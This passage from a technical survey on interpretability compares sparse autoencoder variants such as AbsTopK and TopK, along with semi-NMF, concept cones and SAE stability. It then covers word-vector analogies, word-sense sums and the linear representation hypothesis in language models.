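The columns of $D$ are the atoms, and $b$ is a constant vector. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of the code to zero. Training adjusts $W$, $b_e$, $D$ and $b$ to lower the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ over many activations. The dictionaries are large. Zhu and colleagues, for example, use 16 times as many atoms as the activation has entries.

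SAEs differ mainly in $\sigma$. The table shows what four versions do to the values $u = W^\top x + b_e = (3,\ 1,\ 0.5,\ -5)$.

| Function | Rule | Code |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Replace negative values with zero | (3, 1, 0.5, 0) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 2 | Keep values of at least 2 | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
| TopK, *k* = 2 | Keep the two largest values, unless negative | (3, 1, 0, 0) |
| AbsTopK, *k* = 2 | Keep the two values furthest from zero, with their signs | (3, 0, 0, −5) |

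The first three are the usual choices. None of them can produce a negative weight, so they all discard the −5, although it is the value furthest from zero. SpLiCE's lasso is similar, since its solution for a single atom is a ReLU with a bias of $-\lambda$.

Training moves the atoms to wherever they lower the error, so they can fit the activations better than a fixed list of words. They can also represent things that no word list would include, such as poor cropping, for which Dhimoïla and colleagues found an image-only atom in CLIP. But a learned atom is just a column of numbers. To name it, researchers collect the inputs that give it the largest weights and look for what those inputs have in common, so the name is a guess that has to be tested separately.

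### How AbsTopK follows from sparse coding

Zhu and colleagues start from the problem of finding a sparse code for a fixed dictionary:

$$\min_z\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - (Dz + b)\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

Here $R$ is a penalty that favours sparse codes. A standard method, proximal gradient descent, alternates two steps. The first changes $z$ so as to lower the squared error. The second replaces the result $u$ with a nearby code that has a smaller penalty:

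$$\text{prox}_{\lambda R}(u) = \arg\min_v\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - u\rVert^2 + \lambda R(v)$$

Starting from $z = 0$ with a step size of 1, the first round gives $z = \text{prox}_{\lambda R}(D^\top x - D^\top b)$. If we replace $D$ with a trainable matrix $W$ and $-D^\top b$ with a trainable vector $b_e$, we get the encoder of an SAE. The function $\sigma$ is then the second step, and its form depends on the penalty:

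- If $R$ is the total weight and negative weights are forbidden, $\sigma$ is a ReLU shifted by $\lambda$.
- If $R$ is the number of non-zero weights and negative weights are forbidden, $\sigma$ is JumpReLU. Keeping a value $u$ costs $\lambda$ and dropping it costs $u^2/2$, so the threshold is $\sqrt{2\lambda}$.
- If the code may have at most $k$ non-zero weights and none may be negative, $\sigma$ is TopK.

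In each case, the penalty produces sparse codes even without the extra condition that bans negative weights. Dropping that condition from the third case gives AbsTopK. Sparsity therefore doesn't require positive weights, but we can't tell from the derivation which kind of code matches the model's concepts better.

### One two-sided atom or two atoms

The argument for signed codes is that one atom can represent a concept with two opposite ends. Suppose a model represents gender along one direction $d$, with $+d$ for male and $-d$ for female. A signed code can represent both with one atom, whose sign indicates which applies, while a positive code needs separate atoms for $d$ and $-d$ to represent both. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with an AbsTopK atom that has a positive weight for "man" and a negative weight for "woman" in sentences that are otherwise identical.

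Signed weights save atoms, but a positive code with a larger dictionary can express everything they can, with equally few non-zero weights. We can convert an AbsTopK SAE into an equivalent TopK SAE with twice as many atoms by adding the exact opposite of each atom and of each encoder direction and bias. The values in the earlier example become (3, 1, 0.5, −5, −3, −1, −0.5, 5), and the two largest are 3 and 5. The code then has two positive weights and gives exactly the same rebuilt activation as AbsTopK.

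How much signed codes save depends on how many concepts are exact opposites, and CLIP's antonyms are not. Suppose "hot" is $m + d$ and "cold" is $m - d$, where $m$ is a shared component for temperature. A positive code with a dictionary entry for each concept can describe either with one weight, while a signed code with entries for $m$ and $d$ needs two.

The sign of a weight also has no fixed meaning in AbsTopK. If we flip the signs of an atom, its encoder direction and its bias, the atom's weight changes sign too, and the rebuilt activation stays the same. Whether training assigns "man" a positive or negative weight is therefore arbitrary, and someone has to name both directions of every atom.

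### How well signed codes perform

Zhu and colleagues trained SAEs on four language models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen3-4B, and reported lower reconstruction errors for AbsTopK at most levels of sparsity. They also ran six tests from a standard SAE benchmark on two layers of each model. The table gives the average scores over the eight layers, and higher scores are better throughout.

| Test | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU | Layers where AbsTopK was best |
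|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a classifier's reliance on a misleading feature | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 8 |
| Disrupt one concept without affecting others | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 8 |
| Change one fact about a thing but not others | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Predict a concept from a few weights | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Remove dangerous biological knowledge | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 6 |
| Avoid merging related features | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 |

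AbsTopK has a better average than the other two on every task, but it was best in only 40 of the 48 individual comparisons, so the paper's claim that it outperforms them on every task holds only for the averages. The clearest gain is in the first test. One version of this test starts with a classifier trained on male professors and female nurses, then deletes atoms so that the classifier no longer relies on gender. A two-sided atom can represent both genders, so deleting it may do what would otherwise take two deletions.

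The comparison is hard to interpret because all three kinds of SAE had the same number of atoms. As the mirrored dictionary shows, AbsTopK effectively has twice that number. Comparing it with a TopK SAE that has twice as many atoms would be fairer.

The other main experiment tested steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations. It compared the SAEs with difference-in-means, which uses labelled examples to find one direction per concept by subtracting the average activation for examples without the concept from the average for examples with it. In layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK raised the safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 17.0 to 81.3. Difference-in-means raised it to 80.6 and TopK to 78.2. All three methods lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 77.3 to between 75.2 and 75.9. AbsTopK beat both positive SAEs on both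 measures in all four layers tested, but difference-in-means scored higher than AbsTopK on safety in the other three layers.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) independently tested the switch from TopK to AbsTopK. It reports that reconstruction error fell by about 30 to 40 percent on artificial data but rose on activations from a real language model and a real vision model. The paper notes that the rise contradicts the earlier results and suggests that differences in training may explain it. Allowing signed codes doesn't guarantee a better fit, because the encoder makes only one attempt at choosing the atoms.

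None of these tests measures whether people find signed codes easier or harder to read than positive ones, though readability was the original reason for avoiding negative weights. Zhu and colleagues left out the benchmark's automated interpretability test because other researchers had questioned its reliability. Their codes are also much longer than SpLiCE's, with up to 256 non-zero weights for Qwen3-4B.

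### Positive weights on atoms with negative entries

One way to relax non-negative matrix factorisation is to allow negative weights. Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF) instead keeps the weights positive and lets the atoms have entries of either sign. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses semi-NMF because the activations had negative entries, which positive sums of non-negative atoms can't reproduce.

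Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to language models. They took activations from the small non-linear network in a transformer layer, where each entry is the output of one neuron, and looked for

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \geq 0$$

Each column of $A$ is the activation for one token of text, each column of $Z$ is an atom, and $Y$ holds the weights. The program alternates between solving for $Z$ directly and updating $Y$ by multiplication, which keeps $Y$ non-negative. It also keeps only the entries of each atom with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero, so an atom is a small group of neurons whose entries may be negative.

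Shafran and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini describe each atom from the texts with the largest weights on it. The model then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones, and they checked which set matched the atom better. In the layers shown for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, more than 75% of the atoms matched the sentences written from their description better than the neutral ones. Semi-NMF did about as well on this test as large public SAEs, and better than SAEs of its own size.

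The steering test amplified an atom while the model continued the phrase "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations for the concept and for fluency. Semi-NMF beat the SAEs in every layer and often matched or exceeded difference-in-means. Positive weights can't explain semi-NMF's advantage over the SAEs, because the public SAEs also have non-negative codes. The experiments used at most 400 atoms. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), large-scale systematic comparisons are still limited.

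A weight's sign determines whether the code adds or subtracts the atom, while the sign of each entry in the atom determines which way the atom points along the corresponding axis.

| Method | Weights | Entries of the atoms |
|---|---|---|
| NMF | Zero or positive | Zero or positive |
| Semi-NMF, Conceptor, SpLiCE, SAEs with ReLU or TopK | Zero or positive | Either sign |
| PCA, AbsTopK | Either sign | Either sign |

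Rotating the space can change the signs of a vector's entries without changing its weights on the atoms. For example, the vector (2, 1) is 2 times the atom (1, 0) plus 1 times the atom (0, 1). After a quarter turn, the atoms are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the vector is (−1, 2), which has a negative entry. The weights are still 2 and 1 because a rotation is multiplication by a matrix, which preserves weighted sums.

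Rotating all the vectors in CLIP's joint space together can change the signs of their entries, but it leaves every cosine unchanged, and therefore CLIP's predictions too. In the neuron activations that Shafran and colleagues study, each axis corresponds to one neuron, so the sign of an entry can be meaningful.

A positive weight also doesn't guarantee that an atom promotes the concept it is named after. Shafran and colleagues steered with both each atom and its negative, because some atoms might suppress a concept. They also found suppression in the atoms for the days of the week. Amplifying the neurons that all seven atoms share raised the score of every day name. Amplifying the neurons that only the Sunday atom uses raised the score of "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered each of the other days by 0.4 to 2.0. A model can therefore represent "Sunday" with a positive weight on an atom that partly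 means "not Monday".

### Comparing dictionaries as cones

Named and learned dictionaries both have cones, so we can ask whether one cone contains the other. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) makes this comparison for SAEs and concept bottleneck models. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores an image for concepts chosen by people, then predicts the class from those scores. The scores are $\sigma(W_c\,a + b_c)$, where $a$ is the activation and $\sigma$ here maps each value to between 0 and 1. The paper treats the rows of $W_c$ as the atoms of a named dictionary.

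For each named direction $v_i$, they looked for a short positive sum of SAE atoms that comes close to it:

$$\alpha_i = \arg\min_{\alpha \geq 0}\ \lVert v_i - D\alpha\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_1, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert D\alpha_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert v_i\rVert^2}$$

This is SpLiCE's optimisation problem with a learned dictionary in place of words. Coverage near 1 means the SAE's cone contains most of the named directions. $R^2$ measures how well a linear function of the SAE's code, with weights of either sign, predicts the concept scores. Rocchi and colleagues compared trained TopK SAEs with random, untrained ones on three vision networks, none of which was CLIP. These are the results for ImageNet.

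| Network | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | $R^2$, trained | $R^2$, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The random dictionaries have much higher coverage, although they predict the concepts far worse. Random atoms point in all directions, so their cone takes up much of the space. These experiments use twice as many atoms as dimensions by default, which gives random atoms an even chance of surrounding the origin. If they do, their cone contains every vector. SpLiCE's centred words almost certainly surround the origin too, so they would get high coverage for any set of concepts. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that coverage means little without the other measures.

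Low coverage is also ambiguous because it can occur even when the dictionary is exactly right, which the paper doesn't discuss. The rows of $W_c$ are readout directions, but an SAE's atoms are the vectors that add up to the activation. In the earlier example with "cat" at (1, 0) and "outdoors" at (1, 1), the direction that reads out "cat" was (1, −1). It lies outside the cone of the two concept vectors, so its coverage is only 0.5. The trained SAEs' low coverage and high $R^2$ are what we'd expect if reading out a concept often requires subtracting others.

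Coverage depends strongly on the type of SAE. On bird photographs, it was between 0.14 and 0.25 for TopK and between 0.58 and 0.75 for the ReLU and JumpReLU versions. Allowing more atoms to be active raised coverage, but individual atoms then matched the named directions less closely.

### Do repeated runs find the same atoms?

SpLiCE's dictionary is fixed, but an SAE is trained from random initial weights, so a second run may learn different atoms. If it does, an explanation that uses the first run's atoms may be little help in understanding the model. *Aligned Training* (2026) compares two runs by pairing each atom in one dictionary with its nearest neighbour in the other and averaging the pairs' cosine similarities.

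In models like CLIP, the most heavily used atoms seem to be stable. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) describes five SAEs, each with 4,096 atoms, trained on the same vectors from SigLIP2, a model related to CLIP. The atoms that contributed most to the codes were nearly identical in all five, and they stayed stable when the proportions of images and text in the training data changed. This is encouraging for the main concepts in an explanation, but the result doesn't extend to rarely used atoms.

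Agreement can also appear stronger than it is. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tested sparse coding on CLIP ViT-B/16. Sparse coding optimises each code separately instead of using a one-pass encoder.

| Version | Agreement between runs | Usable atoms | Duplicate atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sparse coding | 0.72 | 25% | 9,270 |
| With a penalty on similar atoms | 0.49 | 100% | 56 |
| Full method | 0.66 | 100% | 1 |

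The plain version had the highest agreement of the three, but most of its atoms were duplicates. The penalty alone removed nearly all the duplicates but lowered agreement considerably. The full method recovered most of the lost agreement with almost no duplicates in its dictionary, which makes its stability more useful.

Shared initial values can also make SAEs seem more stable than they are. Archetypal SAEs, which build their atoms from averages of real activations, seemed to solve the stability problem, but *Aligned Training* attributes their gains to starting the runs from the same initial values.

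Stability between training runs is still a useful check on an atom's name. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs trained on GPT-2 with SAEs trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Many atoms recurred between runs for the real model, but few did for the random one. Atoms that don't recur can still have plausible names, so a plausible name alone isn't evidence that an atom reflects something the model learned.

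### Directions for words in a language model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, returned to a named dictionary with positive weights. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and gave each vocabulary token a direction according to its effect on what the model might write. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, they calculated

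$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The matrix in brackets describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same or a later position. $J_\ell$ is the average of this matrix over positions and 1,000 texts. The matrix $W_U$ turns final activations into token scores, so each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction for one token. Moving an activation along the row for "soccer" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "soccer" at some point.

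Gurnee and colleagues approximate activations by sparse, non-negative combinations of these directions, usually at most 25 at a time. The vectors that such combinations can reach form what they call the J-space, which is a collection of thin cones, like the set of vectors that SpLiCE can reach with a limited number of words. They justify limiting the number of directions by observing that only a few are strongly active at once, but this doesn't explain why the weights should be positive. They do subtract directions when they edit activations, for example to replace "soccer" with "rugby".

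The combinations reconstruct activations poorly, accounting for at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions achieve, and few SAE atoms lie close to the J-space. But the small part they capture has a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's vectors for various concepts into a J-space part, with 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another. When they swapped the J-space parts, the new choice was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders, scaled to the same size.

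Part of this result follows from the method, since they chose the directions for their effect on the model's words. In a second, less circular experiment, they removed the ten strongest directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step reasoning questions fell to nearly zero, but performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly changed. A short positive sum of word directions can therefore leave out most of an activation and still identify a part that matters for some tasks. The method covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

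Gurnee and colleagues also tested positive sums of token embeddings, the kind of input that Conceptor constructs, in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, $(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$, and increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one of the two and switched abruptly at some value of $\alpha$. A 60:40 mixture at the input therefore usually becomes a single country in this model. CLIP's text encoder is much smaller and may behave differently.

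## Word analogies and word senses as early evidence of linear structure

Researchers were adding and subtracting word vectors years before CLIP. Word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) assign each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, often with 300 entries. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. No network processes these static vectors further, so we can compare the sum of two of them directly with the vectors of other words.

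### King minus man plus woman

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". They turned this into a test. Given a pair of words $a$ and $a^*$, such as "man" and "woman", and a third word $b$, such as "king", the program answers with

$$\arg\max_x\ \cos(x,\ b + a^* - a)$$

The difference $a^* - a$ is called the offset. If a relation always has the same offset, the answer should be $b^*$, here "queen".

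The best vectors in their first experiments answered 39.6% of grammatical questions correctly, with a vocabulary of 82,000 words to choose from. The Google analogy test, a later set of 19,544 questions, became a standard benchmark. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) reports that word vectors at the time scored between 40% and 75% on it. The best GloVe model scored under 30% on BATS, a harder set of 98,000 questions about 40 relations.

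### How much of the success is nearness

The standard test doesn't allow $a$, $a^*$ or $b$ as an answer. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this rule and found that the nearest word was $b$ ("king" in the question above) in 93% of cases and $a^*$ in 5%.

A short calculation shows why. Let all word vectors have length 1, and write $o_a = a^* - a$ and $o_b = b^* - b$. The point $b + o_a$ is closer to $b^*$ than to $b$ only if

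$$o_a \cdot o_b\ >\ 1 - \cos(b, b^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert o_b\rVert^2$$

For offsets of equal length, this means their cosine must exceed 0.5. The calculation follows the analysis in *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020), which measured these cosines in word2vec. Within a relation, the average was 0.295 for inflections such as "student" and "students", and below 0.2 for the three other types of relation. The offsets are partly aligned, but usually not closely enough to reach the right word without the rule.

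Once the rule excludes $b$, a program can often find the right answer by choosing a close neighbour of $b$. Linzen tested this by ignoring the first pair and returning the word nearest to $b$, which was right for 70% of plurals. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it gave the right plural in 45% of cases. Over all relations, the nearest neighbour was right about 24% of the time and the full method 60%, so the offset helps, though by very different amounts for different relations.

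Linzen also reversed the questions, which shouldn't matter if the offset is constant. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, and from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states. An exact offset is impossible for cities and states, because if Chicago and another city in Illinois had the same offset to "Illinois", they would have the same vector.

Rogers and colleagues found the same dependence on nearness in BATS, where accuracy fell as the words in a question got further apart. GloVe's accuracy was 59% on inflections but only 8% on derived words, such as "government" from "govern". Rogers and colleagues also noticed that excluding the input words makes some questions impossible. For example, the answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white", which is excluded because it is already in the question.

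Vectors can encode a relation even when they score low on the analogy test for it. Rogers and colleagues cite an experiment by Drozd and colleagues in which a trained method recovered relations that the test had missed because the vectors didn't encode them as one constant difference.

### What survives the controls

Parallel offsets can also arise without any link between the words in a pair. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, the offset from France to Beijing points in roughly the same direction as the one from France to Paris. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared the offsets of correct pairs with those of shuffled pairs from the same relation. Their score is the probability that two correct offsets have a higher cosine similarity than two shuffled ones, so a score of 0.5 is chance level.

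| Relations in BATS | word2vec | GloVe | BERT tokens | GPT-2 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections ("student", "students") | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Derived words ("bake", "baker") | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| World knowledge ("Athens", "Greece") | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Word meanings ("sofa", "couch") | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Constant offsets thus exist for grammar, but they are weak for facts about the world and barely above chance for relations such as synonyms and antonyms. BATS groups male and female pairs like "actor" and "actress" with facts about the world, so the most famous analogy comes from a type of relation whose offsets are not very consistent on average. The last two columns show results for the token tables of two language models, which are the same kind of object as CLIP's token table.

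### Why there would be a common offset

Most explanations start from how often words occur together. The dot products of word2vec and GloVe vectors approximate the logarithm of these frequencies, after a correction for how common each word is. Suppose that for every word $\chi$ in the vocabulary

$$\frac{p(\chi \mid \text{queen})}{p(\chi \mid \text{king})} \approx \frac{p(\chi \mid \text{woman})}{p(\chi \mid \text{man})}$$

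so that "she", for example, is more common near "queen" than near "king" by the same factor as it is near "woman" compared with "man". Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal differences, and therefore into equal offsets.

*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) gives exact conditions under which the offset between paired words' vectors is the same for every pair, assuming among other things that the vectors reproduce the word statistics without error. One condition is that a measure of how often the paired words occur together is the same for every pair. *Analogies Explained* (2019) instead derives the analogy from the idea that "man" and "queen" together paraphrase "king" and "woman", and splits the remaining distance between "king" − "man" + "woman" and "queen" into separate error terms.

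Neither result explains where the equal ratios come from. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose that words have attributes, such as royal or female, and that each attribute affects the surrounding words independently. With 1 for yes and −1 for no, "king" is (1, −1), "man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (−1, 1), so

$$(1,-1) - (-1,-1) + (-1,1) = (1,1)$$

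which is "queen". Independent effects multiply, so their logarithms add up. Changing "female" from −1 to 1 then shifts the logarithms by the same amount for a royal word as for any other, and the word vectors have exactly the same offset.

Korchinski and colleagues took word counts from Wikipedia and deleted the joint occurrences of the pairs in a relation, such as "king" with "queen". Surprisingly, analogy accuracy hardly changed. The model accounts for this, since the offset comes from how often "king" and "queen" each occur with all the other words, and deleting a few pairs leaves those counts in place.

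But the data don't show exact offsets, since the measured cosines are around 0.3 or lower. The theory explains why a common component exists, though real words depart from it considerably. One reason, according to Korchinski and colleagues, is that words like "bank" have several meanings, which complicates their statistics.

### One vector for several senses

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied what happens to such words. "Tie" can be an item of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, but word2vec and GloVe give it only one vector. Arora and colleagues argue that

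$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}} + \dots, \qquad \alpha_i \geq 0$$

where $v_{\text{tie1}}$ is the vector that the clothing sense would have if someone had labelled every occurrence of "tie" by its sense before training. For two senses that occur $f_1$ and $f_2$ times, the weights are

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{f_1}{f_1 + f_2}, \qquad \alpha_2 = \frac{f_2}{f_1 + f_2}$$

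If 70 of 100 occurrences of "tie" refer to clothing and 30 to drawn matches, the vector for "tie" is 0.7 times the clothing vector plus 0.3 times the match vector.

The proof uses Arora and colleagues' model of text, in which a word's vector is approximately a fixed matrix times the average of the vectors of the words around it. If 70 of a word's 100 occurrences refer to clothing and 30 to matches, the average over all 100 is 0.7 times the average for clothing plus 0.3 times the average for matches. Multiplying by the matrix preserves this weighted sum. The weights are shares of a count, so they are positive without any added constraint.

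The model simplifies text by assuming that a slowly drifting topic determines which words appear. Ethayarajh and colleagues criticised an earlier version for assuming that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, which real ones generally aren't. The experiments are therefore important.

In the most direct test, Arora and colleagues created artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of either word in a pair with a single invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for it. Both "senses" then had known vectors and frequencies. With 1,000 such pairs, the average cosine between the trained GloVe vector and the predicted sum was 0.91. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77.

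For real ambiguous words, they built sense vectors from the definitions and example sentences in WordNet, a lexical database. The average cosine between a word's vector and the closest weighted sum of its sense vectors was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the type of word vector. For a random vector in 300 dimensions and three random sense vectors, the cosine would be only about 0.1. This supports the claim that a word's vector is close to a weighted sum of its sense vectors, but it doesn't show that the weights are positive, because the closest sum could have negative weights. A stricter comparison would have used the senses of a different word instead of random vectors.

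### Recovering the senses

The formula alone isn't enough to find the senses of "tie", since infinitely many sets of vectors have the same sum. Arora and colleagues solved this by decomposing all words at once with a shared dictionary of about 2,000 learned atoms, allowing each word at most five. There are far fewer atoms than words, so many words have to share each atom. The clothing sense of "tie", for example, shares an atom with words such as "trousers" and "waistcoat".

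The five atoms for "tie" have these nearest words:

- "trousers", "blouse", "waistcoat"
- "season", "teams", "winning"
- "scoreline", "goalless", "equaliser"
- "wires", "cables", "wiring"
- "operatic", "soprano", "mezzo"

The last atom is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say that the final one or two often are. *xSense* (2018) links these atoms to the dictionary of a k-sparse autoencoder, an early relative of the TopK networks described above.

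The program allowed negative weights, but Arora and colleagues report that most weights came out non-negative. They suggest that the topics in which a word appears explain its use better than the topics in which it doesn't. The result is some of the best evidence for positive codes because the method didn't require them, though it would be stronger if they gave the fraction of weights that were non-negative. As with AbsTopK, the sign of an atom is arbitrary, so we can always make at least half the weights positive by flipping atoms, and "most" is informative only if it means well over half.

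They also tested whether the atoms match dictionary senses. For each of 200 ambiguous words, the program was given 20 candidate senses, each described by eight related words, and had to pick out the word's true senses. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, about as well as non-native English speakers. The non-negative vectors of Murphy and colleagues scored 25 and 28 percentage points lower on these two measures, even though people found them easy to read, so readable vectors don't necessarily separate the senses of a word.

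### Differences and contents

An analogy describes the difference between two vectors but not the contents of either. If the offset from male to female is (0, 2), "king" could be (3, −1) or (−5, 4), and "queen" would be two units further along the second axis in both cases. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong et al., 2025) lists such offsets among the forms of the linear representation hypothesis, along with steering and linear probes. The sense sums support the additive form instead, because they describe the contents of a single vector.

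Finding "queen" from the other three words requires subtraction. Another of Linzen's baselines left it out and looked for the word closest to $a^* + b$, or "woman" plus "king". It was right about 31% of the time, roughly half as often as the full method. We can remove the minus sign by moving "man" to the other side:

$$\text{king} + \text{woman} \approx \text{queen} + \text{man}$$

Both sums have only positive weights. If the analogy were exact, they would be the same vector, so ordinary words can also give one vector two positive codes.

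The sense sums are the closest precedent for Conceptor and SpLiCE, because all three express one vector as a short sum of meaningful vectors with weights of zero or more. Given the sense sums, we would also expect mixtures like the bird and the machine that Conceptor found in "crane". But in Arora and colleagues' theorem, each weight is the share of a word's occurrences that have a given sense. Conceptor chooses weights that help to denoise images, and SpLiCE chooses weights that rebuild an image vector, so neither kind measures how often anything occurs.

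Even with static word vectors, a word's weight in a sum doesn't directly measure how similar the sum is to that word. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, an equally weighted sum of two word2vec vectors is more similar to the rarer word.

The theorem also covers only vectors learned from the words around each word, and it describes them as stored in the table. In Conceptor, a transformer then processes the sum, and its layers can use the rest of the prompt to favour one sense of "crane" over the other. Fournier and colleagues' results for BERT and GPT-2 show that a transformer's token table can contain consistent offsets, but they measured these before any layer had changed the vectors.

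## The linear representation hypothesis tested on counterfactual word pairs

Besides the token table at its input, a language model has a table of output vectors, one for each token it can produce. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked in this table for offsets like the one from "king" to "queen". They also proved how such offsets relate to linear probes and steering. They didn't test the hypothesis in the additive form that Conceptor and SpLiCE rely on.

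### A concept as a set of word pairs

A language model turns the text so far, $x$, into a context vector $\lambda(x)$, which is the last layer's output at the last position. Each token $y$ has an output vector $\gamma(y)$, and the model gives it the probability

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y')}}$$

This is the same kind of formula that CLIP uses to match an image with captions, except that the vectors can have any length.

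Park and colleagues define a concept as anything that can change while everything else stays the same. Pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" define the concept male⇒female, where the arrow marks the positive direction. Two concepts are *causally separable* if they can vary freely. For example, male⇒female and English⇒French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't switch to both languages at once.

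A concept $W$ can have a direction in each of the two spaces. Its output direction $\gamma_W$ exists if every pair satisfies

$$\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}) = \alpha\,\gamma_W, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

where $\alpha$ may differ from pair to pair. This is less strict than a constant offset, since the differences only have to be parallel. The context direction $\lambda_W$ is the direction of the difference between two contexts that change the probability of $W$ and nothing else. An example is "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,".

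### From word pairs to probes and steering

If we divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the sums in the denominators cancel:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\,\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma_W$$

The output direction therefore works as a linear probe on the context, and it has an advantage over a trained probe. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French might partly detect whether a text is about men, but a direction computed from word pairs would not.

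Steering adds a multiple of some vector to $\lambda(x)$. To change only the gender of the next word, that vector must have a positive dot product with $\gamma_W$ and a dot product of zero with $\gamma_Z$ for every separable concept $Z$. Park and colleagues proved that $\lambda_W$ has these properties.

The two directions can differ. Suppose the output vectors are

- "king" (0, 0)
- "queen" (1, 0)
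- "roi" (1, 1)
- "reine" (2, 1)

Suppose the output direction for gender is (1, 0) and the one for French is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the context raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 1. Adding (1, −1) still raises the log-odds of "queen" by 1 and leaves those of "roi" unchanged. The right vector for steering gender alone is therefore (1, −1) rather than (1, 0), the difference between the output vectors of "queen" and "king".

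### An inner product from the vocabulary

Pairs of texts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to write, so Park and colleagues calculated $\lambda_W$ from $\gamma_W$ instead. To do this, they had to choose an inner product, a generalisation of the dot product that defines lengths and angles. Training doesn't determine which one to use. If we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every context vector by $A^{-\top}$, the transpose of its inverse, the model's predictions stay the same, but the angles between output vectors can change.

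Park and colleagues therefore chose an inner product by its meaning. In a *causal inner product*, $\langle u, v\rangle = u^\top M v$, separable concepts are at right angles:

$$\gamma_W^\top M\,\gamma_Z = 0$$

The vector $M\gamma_W$ then meets both conditions for steering, so it gives the context direction. To find $M$, they assume that a random token's value on one concept says nothing about its value on a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for example, hardly tells us whether it refers to a woman. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the vocabulary's output vectors, this means

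$$0 = \text{Cov}(\lambda_W\cdot\gamma,\ \lambda_Z\cdot\gamma) = \lambda_W^\top\Sigma\,\lambda_Z = \gamma_W^\top M\Sigma M\,\gamma_Z$$

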